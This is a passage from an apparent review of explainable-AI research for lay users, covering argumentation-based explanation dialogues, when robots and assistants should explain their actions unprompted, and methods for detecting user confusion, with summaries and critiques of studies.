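The chatbot puts all of this into its first message. Frida can then ask for more, and the scheme's ten critical questions cover what she might ask, such as whether the expert is trustworthy or whether another expert's opinion would achieve the same goal. She asks why the chatbot relies on NICE, why this field of medicine is the relevant one, and whether she could take something else. The chatbot uses a further scheme to answer each question. For the last one, it uses the scheme for alternatives to compare the available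 treatments with her record, and replies that paracetamol is the most suitable because she is pregnant.

The conversation is less flexible than it looks because CONSULT prepares every answer in advance. The chatbot asks for a question and its context, reduces both to keywords, and returns the prepared answer that matches them best. It may not be able to handle references to earlier arguments in the conversation, and it uses new sensor readings only after the patient restarts it. If several recommendations stand, it picks one at random, although a patient would probably want to hear how they differ.

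Castagna and colleagues prove that the matching procedure is sound and complete if the user cooperates, meaning that its answers are correct and that it can deliver every stored answer. In the proof, a user who gets a wrong match can ask again until she is satisfied. But a patient who can't recognize the right answer may be satisfied with the answer to a different question.

CONSULT's earlier chatbot, Connie, offered only fixed options. Patients who used the system for seven days in a pilot study missed the natural flow of a conversation with their GP. The EQR chatbot accepts free text, which should help, but when its designers described it, they had planned a study with patients and not yet run it. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mumford and colleagues, 2022) outlines a fuller EQR dialogue that would also let the user deny what the system has said. In that dialogue,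 asking for a reason and denying a statement both count as attacks, so the system must defend its explanation with a counter-argument.

### Extracting arguments from a model that has none

Berman shows how to derive arguments from models that contain none, such as a credit model that adds up points. The method applies to generalised linear models, a common type that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Each argument has up to two parts: a fact about the case (the datum) and a general pattern that connects it to the prediction (the warrant). The loan applicant earns £30,000 and a typical applicant earns £35,000, so the datum is that her income is relatively low. The warrant is that the lender gives higher scores to people with higher incomes.

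People often state only one of the two premises. An argument with an unstated premise is called an enthymeme, and enthymemes are common in everyday speech. Berman quotes the example "Let's walk along Walnut Street. It's shorter." The speaker doesn't add that shorter routes are better, because the listener can easily supply that, and saying it would break Grice's rule against giving more information than the listener needs. The chats about personality contained many explanations of this kind. One person was told that her low openness score was due to her not liking loud, high-energy music. The explainer never mentioned that the system associates such music with openness, but the person replied "ok, I see". The screen did show these general patterns.

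If an explanation leaves out a premise, the listener may supply the wrong one. Berman imagines a bank that adds up the digits of an applicant's annual income and grants the loan if the total is even. Someone who earns €31,000 gets a loan, since 3 + 1 = 4. The bank tells her that it decided "on the basis of your income". This is true, but she will probably conclude, wrongly, that she got the loan because her income was high enough.

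With a linear model, the unstated premise can be guaranteed to be right. The contribution of an input, compared with a typical case, is

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − typical value).

The applicant's income, at 2 points for every £10,000, contributes 2 × (3 − 3.5) = −1. If the lender tells her that her relatively low income counted against her, she will correctly infer that a higher income would have counted in her favour. The contribution and the difference in brackets are both negative, so the weight must be positive. Conversely, if the lender explains the refusal by saying only that higher incomes score better, she can correctly infer that hers is below the typical one.

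A neural network doesn't guarantee this, because it could count a low income against one applicant and in favour of another, depending on their other details. The same sentence about a "relatively low" income could then be as misleading as the explanation from the bank that adds up digits.

Whether a value is low or high also depends on the comparison. Suppose a patient rates her back pain at 4 out of 10 and wants to know how likely surgery is to succeed. Compared with an average patient, whose pain is about 6, her pain is mild and raises the predicted chance of success. Compared with an ideal candidate for surgery, whose pain is 1, it is severe and lowers that chance. Both explanations are true of the same model, but they answer questions with different contrast cases.

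The back-pain example comes from a tool that Swedish spine clinics use when doctors and patients discuss surgery. Berman added extracted arguments to a prototype and asked four orthopaedic surgeons to try it. One wrote down what he would tell an imaginary patient, and his explanation was consistent with the model. Another asked whether the relationship between age and satisfaction was a curve rather than a straight line, so the explanation had revealed an assumption in the model that a doctor could question. Two were unsure how to explain to a patient that the predictions came from historical data. The results are encouraging, but no patients took part, and they would have to supply the missing premises without knowing what a doctor knows.

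### Dialectical reconciliation

Missing premises are one way in which a system and its user can understand a situation differently. Planning researchers address such differences with model reconciliation, which treats an explanation as a set of corrections that make the system's decision understandable to the user. For example, if the kitchen robot's owner thinks the dishwasher is open, the robot only has to tell her that it is shut. This requires the robot to know what she thinks, and the usual methods deliver the whole explanation in one message.

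*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) drops both assumptions. In its framework, the system and the user each have a knowledge base, which is a finite set of logical statements. The system's contains what it knows about the task, while the user's contains what she thinks the system knows and may be empty. Neither can see the other's knowledge base, but both can consult a log of everything said so far.

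Unlike Dung's model, this one looks inside the arguments. An argument is a set of premises that proves a claim, with no contradictions and nothing superfluous. Two arguments are counterarguments to each other if their premises can't all be true together. The user starts by asking about a decision that follows from the system's knowledge base but not from hers, and the dialogue is meant to make it follow from hers too. There are four moves:

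| Move | Who can make it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Query | User | To open the dialogue, and later to ask about a premise of the system's that she can't derive herself and hasn't asked about before |
| Support | System | When it has a new argument for what the user has just queried |
| Refute | Either | When they have a new counterargument to something the other side has said |
| Understand | Either | When they have no other move left |

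The user refutes if she can, queries if she can't refute, and otherwise makes the "understand" move, which ends the dialogue.

In the kitchen, a dialogue could go as follows. The owner queries why the robot went to the dishwasher first. The robot supports its decision by pointing out that the door was shut and that it can't open the door with cups in its gripper. She refutes this, since it could have put the cups down on the worktop. It refutes her argument in turn by saying that the worktop was full. She queries that, and it replies that baking trays were covering the worktop. She objects that she had already put the trays away. The robot has no counterargument to this, so it makes the "understand" move, and then she does too. (The order of moves is the same as in an abstract example by Vasileiou and colleagues.)

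The robot was wrong about the trays, but the dialogue still counts as a success because the owner has learned why it acted that way. She doesn't have to agree, which is why the last move is "understand" and not "accept". However, the framework updates only the user's knowledge base, so the robot could make the same mistake again. Similarly, a loan applicant who proved that her missed payment was an error would understand the lender's decision, but the lender's record would stay the same.

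Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every dialogue ends, because the knowledge bases are finite and neither side may repeat itself. They also prove that every dialogue that ends is successful. This second result depends on their method of updating the user's knowledge base, which adds as many of the system's arguments as needed and deletes whatever contradicts them. It holds for an ideal listener who takes in everything she hears, so it is not evidence that real people will understand.

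They then ran simulations with a program on each side. The knowledge bases came in 16 sizes, from 200 to 800,000, with four levels of conflict between the two sides. The measure of understanding was how similar the user's knowledge base became to the system's, counting both shared statements and shared conclusions. The dialogues increased similarity more than a single message did in 62 of the 64 combinations. These are the smallest case, one of the two exceptions and the largest case:

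| Size | Level of conflict | Moves in the dialogue | Gain from dialogue | Gain from one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 21 | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| 20,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 0.1% | 0.75% |
| 800,000 | 0.8 | 556 | 67.6% | 37.8% |

A longer exchange transfers more statements, so a measure of similarity will usually favour it. No person would sit through 556 moves either.

### The Roomie experiment

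The study with people was much smaller. Participants read a story about Roomie, a new household robot that can't connect to the internet although its owner has paid for the full package. They all asked it, "Why are you disconnected?" One group of 49 then received a single explanation, which a program had calculated on the assumption that they knew only what was in the story. The other 48 could choose from four prepared questions and stop whenever they liked. Afterwards everyone answered four multiple-choice questions about what was wrong and rated their satisfaction. One of the questions was why there had been problems despite the full package (the licence had expired).

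| Group | Participants | Correct answers out of 4 | Satisfaction out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, all | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, more than one question asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The differences between the two main groups were statistically significant, but the gap in comprehension is so large that it raises doubts about the comparison. Each test question had four possible answers, so guessing would produce an average of 1 correct answer, but the group with the single explanation averaged 0.30. People do that badly only if something points them towards wrong answers. The single explanation may have left out most of what the test covered, while the story made wrong answers look likely. A fairer comparison would give one group all the dialogue's answers on a single page.

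The participants who asked more than one question did best, but they had chosen to continue, so they may have been more interested or careful from the start. They also did not have to think of objections themselves, because the four questions were on the screen. The experiment therefore supports letting people ask for more information, but it provides little evidence about whether they can argue with a machine in the way the framework describes.

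### Language models and contestable decisions

The systems described so far need someone to write down the rules, schemes or logical statements. Language models remove much of that work because they can produce arguments on almost any subject. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) use a language model to build the argument framework and a formal calculation to reach a decision from it. They tested this method on deciding whether claims are true.

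Frameworks for such purposes often record support as well as attack, and give each argument a strength between 0 and 1. One common rule for combining strengths takes the difference between the support for an argument and the attack on it. If the support is greater, the argument's own strength moves towards 1 by that fraction of the remaining distance. If the attack is greater, it moves towards 0 in the same way.

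Suppose a lender grants a loan when the claim "this applicant will repay" has a final score of 0.5 or more. The claim starts at 0.5. The applicant's steady income supports it with a strength of 0.6, and her missed payment attacks it with a strength of 0.8. The attack is stronger by 0.2, so the score falls by a fifth, to 0.4, and the lender refuses the loan.

The applicant now adds an argument that the missed payment was a fraudulent charge. If this argument has a strength of 0.9, it reduces the strength of the missed-payment argument by nine-tenths, from 0.8 to 0.08. Support for the claim now exceeds the attack on it by 0.52, so the claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.76, and she gets the loan. She can follow each step and see how her objection changed the result.

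She can't see why her objection was given a strength of 0.9. At 0.2, the claim would have reached only 0.48 and the lender would still have refused her. If a language model supplies the strengths, she can inspect the calculation but not the reasons for its most important inputs. She could at least dispute the number, which she couldn't do if the model had only announced a decision.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) puts this approach on a website for yes-or-no decisions. The site displays the arguments, lets users contest mistakes in the reasoning, and can draw on trusted outside sources, so users can check the model's arguments against them.

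A correction in such a system applies to one case, so the next person may run into the same mistake. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) addresses this with ArgEval, a system that maps the available options, builds a general argument framework for each, and then applies these frameworks to particular cases. Correcting a framework therefore corrects all later decisions that depend on it. In a test on choosing treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, the system's recommendations were in line with clinical practice.

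For lenders, this could mean that one successful complaint about how the system treats people who have recently moved would help everyone in that position. But a lender could hardly let each applicant change the rules for everyone else, so someone would have to approve the changes. Lay users could point out a mistake in the shared framework but would probably need staff to correct it. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) calls in its subtitle for AI agents that "reason with us, not for us". How far that includes lay users will depend on how their corrections are handled.

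### Too many arguments, and arguments that only persuade

Large frameworks are hard for lay users to take in. Dispute trees reduce the problem, but a language model can easily generate twenty serious objections to a decision, and the tree then needs at least one branch for each. A conversation keeps this manageable by presenting one branch at a time, but the user has to know which branch to ask about. Patients using the EQR chatbot have to work this out entirely on their own, whereas Roomie's users had a list of questions to choose from. A list is probably better for people who don't know what could have gone wrong.

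A more serious objection is that a good argument for a decision may not be the reason for it. Berman describes an imaginary man called Oliver, whose caseworker turns down his application for sickness benefit, saying he could do other kinds of work. In fact the caseworker suspects him of faking his symptoms, because there has been a lot of benefit fraud in his neighbourhood. The stated reason might survive every attack in an argument framework and still have played no part in the decision.

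This objection is weak against systems like CONSULT, where the calculation over arguments produces the recommendation, but much stronger against arguments that someone adds to a neural network's output afterwards. Even in a system like CONSULT, whoever builds the framework can leave out objections that are hard to answer, so whether the user can add her own arguments matters more than how many she can read.

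Few studies have examined whether argumentation suits people, as Vasileiou and colleagues note, and their own 97 participants all had at least an undergraduate education. The existing tests also don't separate the effect of arguments from the effect of extra information. An experiment could do that by giving two groups the same facts about a decision, to one as a plain list and to the other as claims, objections and replies, and then asking both groups to find a mistake in the decision.

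## When do people want an explanation they have not asked for?

Conversations and arguments don't help someone who never asks the first question. In Stange and Kopp's *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* (2023), participants hesitated to ask a robot for explanations even when specifically instructed to. A system that explains only when asked may therefore leave users confused, but one that explains every step will soon annoy them. A system could instead predict, from its own behaviour, which actions need an explanation.

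Most proposals for when to explain unprompted rely on surprise. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) argues that non-expert users generally trust their household robots, so when they ask for an explanation, the robot has probably done something they didn't expect. In the psychology experiments reported in *Surprise* (2013), people who had to explain an event rated it as less surprising than people who answered comprehension questions about it. This suggests that surprise partly reflects how hard an event is to explain. If so, a robot could prevent some surprise by explaining first, as *Explanation to Avert Surprise* (Gervasio, Myers and colleagues, 2018) proposes. According to Sado and colleagues, the agent in that paper explains itself when an action departs from its past behaviour, or would seem unusual or contrary to plan.

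### A survey about a kitchen robot

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, tested whether surprise makes people want an explanation. Their example is a robot that goes to the dishwasher while the cups are still on the table. The 33 participants were students, doctoral researchers and faculty members, and 70% were aged 25 to 34. They saw a still picture of a kitchen with a robot and read three to six short scenarios, each describing a robot action that was likely to be unexpected. For each scenario, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said yes or no to wanting an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six explanations from 1 to 5.

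Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% interval 1.93 to 5.62). The odds are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. The published model has baseline odds of 0.22, so the odds for someone who was not at all surprised (a rating of 1) are 0.22 × 3.3 = 0.73, a probability of 42%. The probability rises to 71% at a rating of 2 and 89% at a rating of 3.

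Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, describe a likely reason why 42% of people would want an explanation of something that didn't surprise them. People tend to accept any explanation they are offered because there seems to be no downside, which researchers call the why-not mentality. Asking open questions avoids this problem, but people then have to imagine which explanations they might have wanted. An earlier study described in the paper avoided both problems by making explanations available at every point in a program and recording which ones people requested.

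The why-not mentality should increase the number of yes answers at every level of surprise, so it is a stronger reason to doubt the 42% than the upward trend. But the trend is less certain than the interval suggests, because the model was fitted to 120 answers from only 33 people, and answers from the same person tend to be alike. The participants were also all academics, and they imagined the robot's behaviour instead of seeing it.

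The usefulness ratings differed widely:

| Content of the explanation | Mean usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant further action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

Explanations that gave only the robot's goal scored badly, although people who watched animated cars had preferred explanations that seemed to be about the car's goals. The results probably differ because those viewers had to work out where the car was going, while the robot's owner already knows its goal.

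### A list of expected actions

Wang, Calandra and Klös then designed two procedures for belief-desire-intention agents. The first determines when to explain. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions the user expects next. She may expect an action because it follows from her order, because it usually comes after the previous one (going through a door after opening it), or because she has seen the robot do it before. When the robot adopts a plan, it checks whether each action is on the list for the previous action. If it isn't, the robot marks it for explanation and adds it to the list. The robot explains the action just before carrying it out.

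Suppose the designer of the dishwasher robot has filled in the lists in advance. The lists include every step below except the first, because the owner expects the robot to go to the table as soon as she gives the order.

| Previous step | Next step | Expected on the first evening? | Expected on the second evening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's order | Go to the dishwasher | No, so the robot explains | Yes |
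| Go to the dishwasher | Open the door | Yes | Yes |
| Open the door | Go to the table | Yes | Yes |
| Go to the table | Pick up the cups | Yes | Yes |
| Pick up the cups | Go to the dishwasher | Yes | Yes |
| Go to the dishwasher | Put the cups in the rack | Yes | Yes |

The robot gives one explanation on the first evening and none on the second. If all the lists had started empty, it would have explained all six steps on the first evening and still none on the second. This works only if the order counts as a step, because the published procedure compares only neighbouring actions within a plan and would otherwise skip the first action, which is the surprising one.

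The second procedure determines what the robot says. It collects the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current plan and any larger plans containing that one, then finds the next action that will change one of those conditions. In the kitchen, the condition is that the door is shut and the action is opening it, so the robot could say, "The dishwasher is shut, so I'm going to open it." The owner might still wonder why the robot didn't bring the cups along. The robot would mention the limits of its gripper only if the programmer had made them a condition of one of the plans.

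Wang, Calandra and Klös built a prototype that runs in a simulated household. They have not yet tested it with users or on a physical robot, and the example already shows several weaknesses.

The robot treats a step as understood once it has explained it. If the owner was on the phone during the explanation on the first evening, the robot still adds the step to its list. On the second evening, when she is confused to see it go to the dishwasher, it says nothing. The robot can keep a separate list for each user, so that someone who didn't hear the order can get an explanation, but it would need to know who was in the room and whether they were listening. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) points to work on choosing whether to explain before, during or after an event according to the listener's level of attention.

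The lists also record what the robot did but not why. Suppose the door is already open on the third evening, and the robot goes to the dishwasher first to take out some clean plates. This step is on the list, so the robot doesn't explain it, and the owner may assume the door is shut again. Storing the reason with each step would solve this. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) goes further and gives the robot a full model of what the user expects from it. The robot measures how far this model differs from its own and chooses the statement that would add most to the user's understanding. Like model reconciliation, this requires a good estimate of what the user thinks.

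The lists also leave out what is at stake. *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (2021) agrees that people need more explanation for unfamiliar behaviour than for something the system does regularly. But it gives the example of a system that recommends lowering the temperature in a greenhouse with hundreds of seeds. The user will want a reason for that more than for a film suggestion.

### Failures and other problems

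A robot that drops a cup has not chosen an unexpected action, so a list of expected actions would not detect the problem. Yet people want explanations of failures too. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues showed 186 participants 16 videos of seven types of situation and asked whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. Four videos showed the robot succeeding. There were two each of the other types:

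- errors, in grasping and in speech;
- inability, such as a broken wrist;
- suboptimal actions, such as a poor choice of path;
- violations of social norms, which concerned distance and conversation;
- uncertainty about a location or a path;
- unforeseen circumstances.

In the study, people rated an explanation of why the robot had acted as it did as one of the two best responses in every type of situation except success. Other responses, such as apologising or asking for help, were useful in far fewer situations. People's preferences did not correlate significantly with personal factors such as their general attitude to robots.

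These participants were also imagining themselves in the situation, but unlike the kitchen survey, this study included ordinary successes for comparison and let participants rate other responses above an explanation. Their interest in explanations is therefore harder to attribute to the why-not mentality.

In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, Han and Yanco (2020) showed 372 participants a video in which someone asks a robot to hand over a cup and the robot fails to pick it up. Participants didn't know that the cup was slightly out of reach. The robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at the cup and repeatedly moved its arm towards it. In half of the videos, the robot also shook its head. Participants wanted an explanation in all six versions. They found the arm movement unclear, and they took the headshake to mean that the robot was refusing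 to obey.

The most common reason for wanting an explanation was that the failure didn't meet people's expectations (98 people, 26.3%). Another 82 said they wanted to confirm that the robot would do the task, would do it correctly or was capable of it. Forty-three (11.6%) wanted to fix the robot or get it fixed, and 21 wanted to correct their own actions. Surprise is a good sign that such people need an explanation, but the explanation has to do more than calm their surprise. If a robot can't reach a cup, for example, someone who wants to help needs to know that the cup is too far away so that she can move it.

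A robot can sometimes give this information before it fails. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, had 186 people watch videos of a robot that was supposed to put a screw into a kit of parts. Each participant saw three failures, each with a different kind of explanation. One robot said only that it could not complete its task. A second waited until an action had failed, then named the action, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw". A third kept checking the assumptions behind its plan, such as whether the screws were still in place. When an assumption proved false, this robot immediately said which one and what it would be unable to do as a result.

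Participants rated the third robot as more intelligent and trustworthy, and its explanations as more understandable and better timed. But its explanations were also more informative, giving the cause as well as the action that failed. The study therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from speaking earlier. Zhu and Williams (2020) likewise found a positive relationship between trust and explanations that a robot gives before it acts.

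Surprised users may most need an explanation when they also dislike what the robot did. Stange and Kopp showed 97 people six videos of surprising robot behaviour, each with an explanation. The explanations made all but the most understandable behaviour significantly easier to understand. They also made three of the four undesirable behaviours seem more desirable, but didn't significantly change how desirable the other behaviours seemed. So the kitchen robot's owner may not need an explanation if it surprises her by finishing early.

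### Comparisons of the policies

Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, compared explaining always, on request and never. Each of their 60 participants worked with a robot to search a collapsed building in the video game *Minecraft*. The robot, which a researcher secretly controlled, looked for victims. The participant watched its video feed and marked victims, blocked passages and new openings on a map. The two had agreed on a route, but in each of two 20-minute missions the robot met four blockages and four unexpected openings that made it change its plan. There were four groups of 15:

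- **Always:** the robot explained every change of plan without being asked, and answered questions.
- **On request:** it explained only when the participant asked.
- **On request, with practice:** the same, but participants had started their training by asking the robot a question.
- **Never:** it replied to requests for an explanation by saying that it was unable to help.

The researchers added the third group because most people in a pilot test never asked the robot for information. Practice made participants ask more questions about the robot's location and progress, but they did not ask "why" any more often than the group without practice.

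The policy had no significant effect on the share of victims that participants identified correctly, their workload or their trust in the robot, and no significant overall effect on the accuracy of their maps. In comparisons between individual groups, the "always" group drew more accurate maps than the group that had practised asking (p = 0.020), but not more accurate maps than the group that got no explanations. Wang, Calandra and Klös cite this experiment as evidence that well-timed explanations improve team performance, but its main results don't support that claim. Chiou and colleagues suggest that explanations may have mattered little because participants could often see the blockage on the video feed.

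The experiment also didn't test a robot that explains everything. Even the "always" robot gave an unprompted explanation only when it departed from the agreed plan, so its policy was close to the list of expected actions.

*Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) compared constant explanations with triggered ones on a simulated smartwatch. In the study, 44 people watched 30-second videos filmed from someone else's point of view and imagined being that person. An AI assistant then recommended an action, such as opening an app, which they could accept or dismiss. Each participant received ten recommendations under each of four conditions: no explanation, a text that was always shown, four short items with icons that were always shown, and an adaptive display of the same items. The adaptive display appeared automatically when the system had low confidence in its recommendation,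 which was half the time. Otherwise participants had to press a button to see it.

Participants rated their satisfaction with the assistant's recommendations 0.43 points lower on a seven-point scale when the display was adaptive than when it was constant. Both constant explanations increased trust and satisfaction compared with no explanation, but the adaptive display did not. In interviews, 30 people complained about the extra effort the adaptive display required, although 28 wanted more control over how much explanation they saw. When participants ranked the four conditions, the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly. Participants also understood the assistant about equally well with all three.

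This shows the risk of poor timing, but the study did not test surprise as a trigger. Whether an explanation appeared automatically depended on the assistant's confidence, and a confident recommendation can still puzzle the user. She then has to press a button for the explanation she needs, while explanations of unsurprising recommendations appear on their own. Nearly all the participants (43) wanted some personalisation, such as explanations for unfamiliar tasks and fewer for familiar ones. A list of expected actions is meant to provide this.

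Two studies compared robots that offer help with robots that wait to be asked. They concern help in general, not explanations, but they suggest that people may not prefer what works best. Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people build a coloured tower from memory. Although the robot's assistance made the task take longer, 67% preferred the robot that took the initiative. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), pairs of people tried to get out of an escape room with a humanoid robot. More pairs escaped with a robot that spoke only when addressed, although the difference may be due to chance. People who had used language models solved the early puzzles faster with this robot, perhaps because they were used to asking a machine for help.

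### What each policy assumes about the user

| Policy | Assumption about the user | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Always explain | She has attention to spare and can pick out what she needs | She stops listening and misses the one explanation that matters |
| Explain on request | She notices that something needs explaining, knows what to ask and is willing to ask | She thinks the robot is broken and switches it off |
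| Explain when triggered | She expects what the system predicts she expects | She sees the robot go to the dishwasher for the first time on the second evening |

A lay user has the hardest task when a system explains itself only on request. The robot's owner can at least see it pass the table, but CK, the phone customer who was refused, may never have heard of the scoring program and so could hardly have asked about it. Even a user who knows that something is wrong may not know which question would help. If the robot leaves a cup behind, its owner may ask it to try again when she should be asking whether it can see the cup.

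A system that explains itself when something surprises the user saves that person from having to ask, but it misses people who are confused about something else. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) used a survey to collect 315 needs for explanation from 84 people, and the most common kind was about how to use the software. Someone who can't find a function, for example, needs an explanation even though the program has done nothing unexpected.

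A household robot could combine the policies by explaining actions that its owner probably doesn't expect and answering questions about everything else. Chiou and colleagues recommend this for rescue robots, and it seems sensible for everyday tasks, where a missed explanation usually does little harm.

Explaining only surprising decisions is less suitable when the consequences are serious. A loan applicant who has been refused several times may expect another refusal and not think to ask why, even if the lender's records wrongly show a missed payment. She would then get no explanation and would never discover the error. The lender should therefore explain every loan refusal.

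## How can a system tell that a user is confused, and should it then speak?

A robot that predicts which of its actions will surprise people will miss some confused users, such as an owner who was on the phone when it explained itself. It could also look for signs of confusion, such as a frown, a long pause or a command given three times. These signs are easy to misread, so the robot may interrupt users with explanations they don't need.

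### What confusion is

Most research on confusion comes from education. In *Confusion*, D'Mello and Graesser (2014) describe it as the feeling people have when new information conflicts with what they know, or when they can't fit it into their mental model. They produced confusion in experiments by describing a doorbell that dinged briefly and then stopped, by having two animated characters contradict each other, and by telling learners that their correct answers were wrong. Missing information has the same effect. In a study by Silvia that they cite, people found unfamiliar poems interesting if they had the background they needed and confusing if they didn't.

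Surprise depends on how unexpected an event is, while confusion depends on whether the person can make sense of it. The robot's owner may be surprised when it passes the table, but if she then notices that the dishwasher is shut, she has no reason to be confused.

Confusion often helps people learn. In the experiments with contradictory characters, learners who were confused by the contradictions learned substantially more than they did without contradictions. Those who weren't confused gained nothing extra. When people tried to work out why a device had broken down, those who partly resolved their confusion did better on a later test than those who stayed confused. D'Mello and Graesser's model therefore has a zone of optimal confusion. If people stay confused for too long, they become frustrated, and eventually get bored and give up. Nobody has yet measured how long is too long, which probably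 varies with the person and task.

Sullins, Console and colleagues, in *Not all confusion is productive*, call confusion productive if the learner can resolve it, immediately or eventually, and hopeless if they can't. Only hopeless confusion clearly calls for help. But these definitions depend on how the episode ends, so a system can't apply them while the person is still thinking. It has to judge by how long the confusion has lasted and whether the person is making progress. A tutor should usually wait longer before helping than a household robot should, because the robot's owner isn't trying to learn by working through the problem.

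### Signs in what people do

Waiting for users to say they are confused doesn't work well. D'Mello and Graesser examined 1,167 responses that 28 learners gave to a tutoring program, and only one was "I'm confused".

Deters and colleagues catalogued less direct signs. In late 2024 they asked 66 people to name the last three programs they had used, recall when they had needed an explanation, and describe what they had done and felt. Two researchers sorted the answers into 17 kinds of behaviour, eight system events (such as crashes and long loading times) and 14 emotions and physical reactions.

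The most common behaviour, found in 44 of 156 descriptions, was going back and forth in the program. People also cancelled what they were doing, repeated an action, restarted the program, clicked rapidly or did nothing for a while. How soon the system should explain depends on the sign of confusion. One wrong password may be a typing error, but several suggest that the user needs help.

Some needs are hard to detect. About 90% of the 35 needs concerning the system's behaviour came with a recognisable pattern, but only one of the 11 concerning privacy and security did. Someone who wonders what a program does with her data may keep using it as usual.

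The catalogue is also based only on people who needed an explanation. It shows how often they went back and forth, but a system has to estimate how likely someone who does so is to need one. A shopper comparing two products, for example, can go back and forth without being confused. Deters and colleagues have not yet tested how well the signs work in practice.

### Signs in the face and voice

Confused learners tend to lower their brows and tighten their eyelids, according to research that D'Mello and Graesser review. They answer more slowly and briefly, with fewer connecting words such as "because". In speech, a higher pitch is associated with uncertainty.

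*Detecting Interlocutor Confusion in Situated Human-Avatar Dialogue* (Li, Kelleher and Ross, 2022) reports an early pilot that analysed video calls between 19 people and an animated character controlled by a researcher. Some tasks were clear and others were meant to confuse, such as working out how many teachers were in a playground with 66 people, including 28 girls and an unstated number of boys. Software that estimates emotions from faces found negative ones in 35% of the video frames from the confusing tasks and 24% of those from the clear ones. Head position and gaze also differed, but the participants' own ratings of their confusion did not differ significantly overall. Li and colleagues conclude that people don't always know they are confused. Alternatively, some of the tasks may have failed to confuse them, and the software may have detected something else, such as annoyance with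 the character.

In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025), forty people each had six conversations about recipes with a robot that sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant remarks or gave too much or too little information. After each exchange, they pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake. The researchers then trained models to predict these answers from video of the users' faces.

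The measure of success was the probability that a model ranks a random exchange with a mistake above a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best model reached 0.48. The same approach reached 0.78 on short internet clips of people who were obviously confused, so it could recognise confusion when it was visible. People did no better than the models on the conversations. Seventeen people judged 20 exchanges without sound and were right 56% of the time, while calling every exchange fine would have scored 70%. Users evidently noticed many mistakes without showing it, though having a button to press may have made them less expressive.

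Newer models that process both images and text can recognise visible confusion without special training. *ConfusionBench* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 450 two-second clips of learners, about half of which showed confusion. The model classified 79.8% of the clips correctly. It recognised 89% of the confused clips but also wrongly flagged about 29% of the others as confused. The 89% figure overstates the model's ability, because the same model had helped to select the confused clips.

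In ten five-minute videos of learners, Gemini flagged 201 episodes of confusion and the researchers marked 101. Only 38% of Gemini's flags matched one of theirs. Part of the mismatch came from one learner whom the researchers had marked as confused for the entire five minutes. Gemini split this episode into 22 flags, none of which counted as a match. Measured by time, 73% of what Gemini flagged had also been marked as confusion by the researchers. But the researchers judged confusion from the learners' faces and not from the learners' own reports, so the test doesn't cover people who are confused and don't show it.

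People who are concentrating often look displeased, so faces can also mislead in the other direction. In the user study for *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), software read disgust in 62.5% of the cases where users reported attention. The software matched users' reports only 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Accuracy also depends heavily on the test set-up. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) reports 93.5% accuracy at detecting a robot's errors from users' faces in one set-up and 74.0% in another.

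### Predicting who needs help

A system may do better by learning what is normal for each user. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for people answering general-knowledge questions on a computer. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal, and software recorded how often the cursor changed direction or stood still. The system estimated mental load from each source, taking into account the question's known difficulty. If the higher of the two estimates passed a threshold, a pop-up offered help. A user who accepted could select any part of the question for a language model to explain.

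The threshold started at 12 and changed after every question. If the system had made no offer and the user answered incorrectly, the threshold fell by 4 so that the next offer would come sooner. If the user had declined an offer and answered correctly, the threshold rose by 4. Other outcomes moved it by 1 or 2.

In a laboratory study, 32 people answered 20 questions to calibrate the system and then 20 more under each of three conditions, in random order. The threshold followed the rules in one condition, moved in the opposite direction in another, and moved at random in the third. After each question, participants said whether they had needed help.

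| How the threshold moved | Correct answers | Judged the need for help correctly | Offers made | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the rules | 62% | 61% | 14.0 | 9.8 |
| At random | 55% | 48% | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| Opposite to the rules | 51% | 43% | 11.5 | 6.0 |

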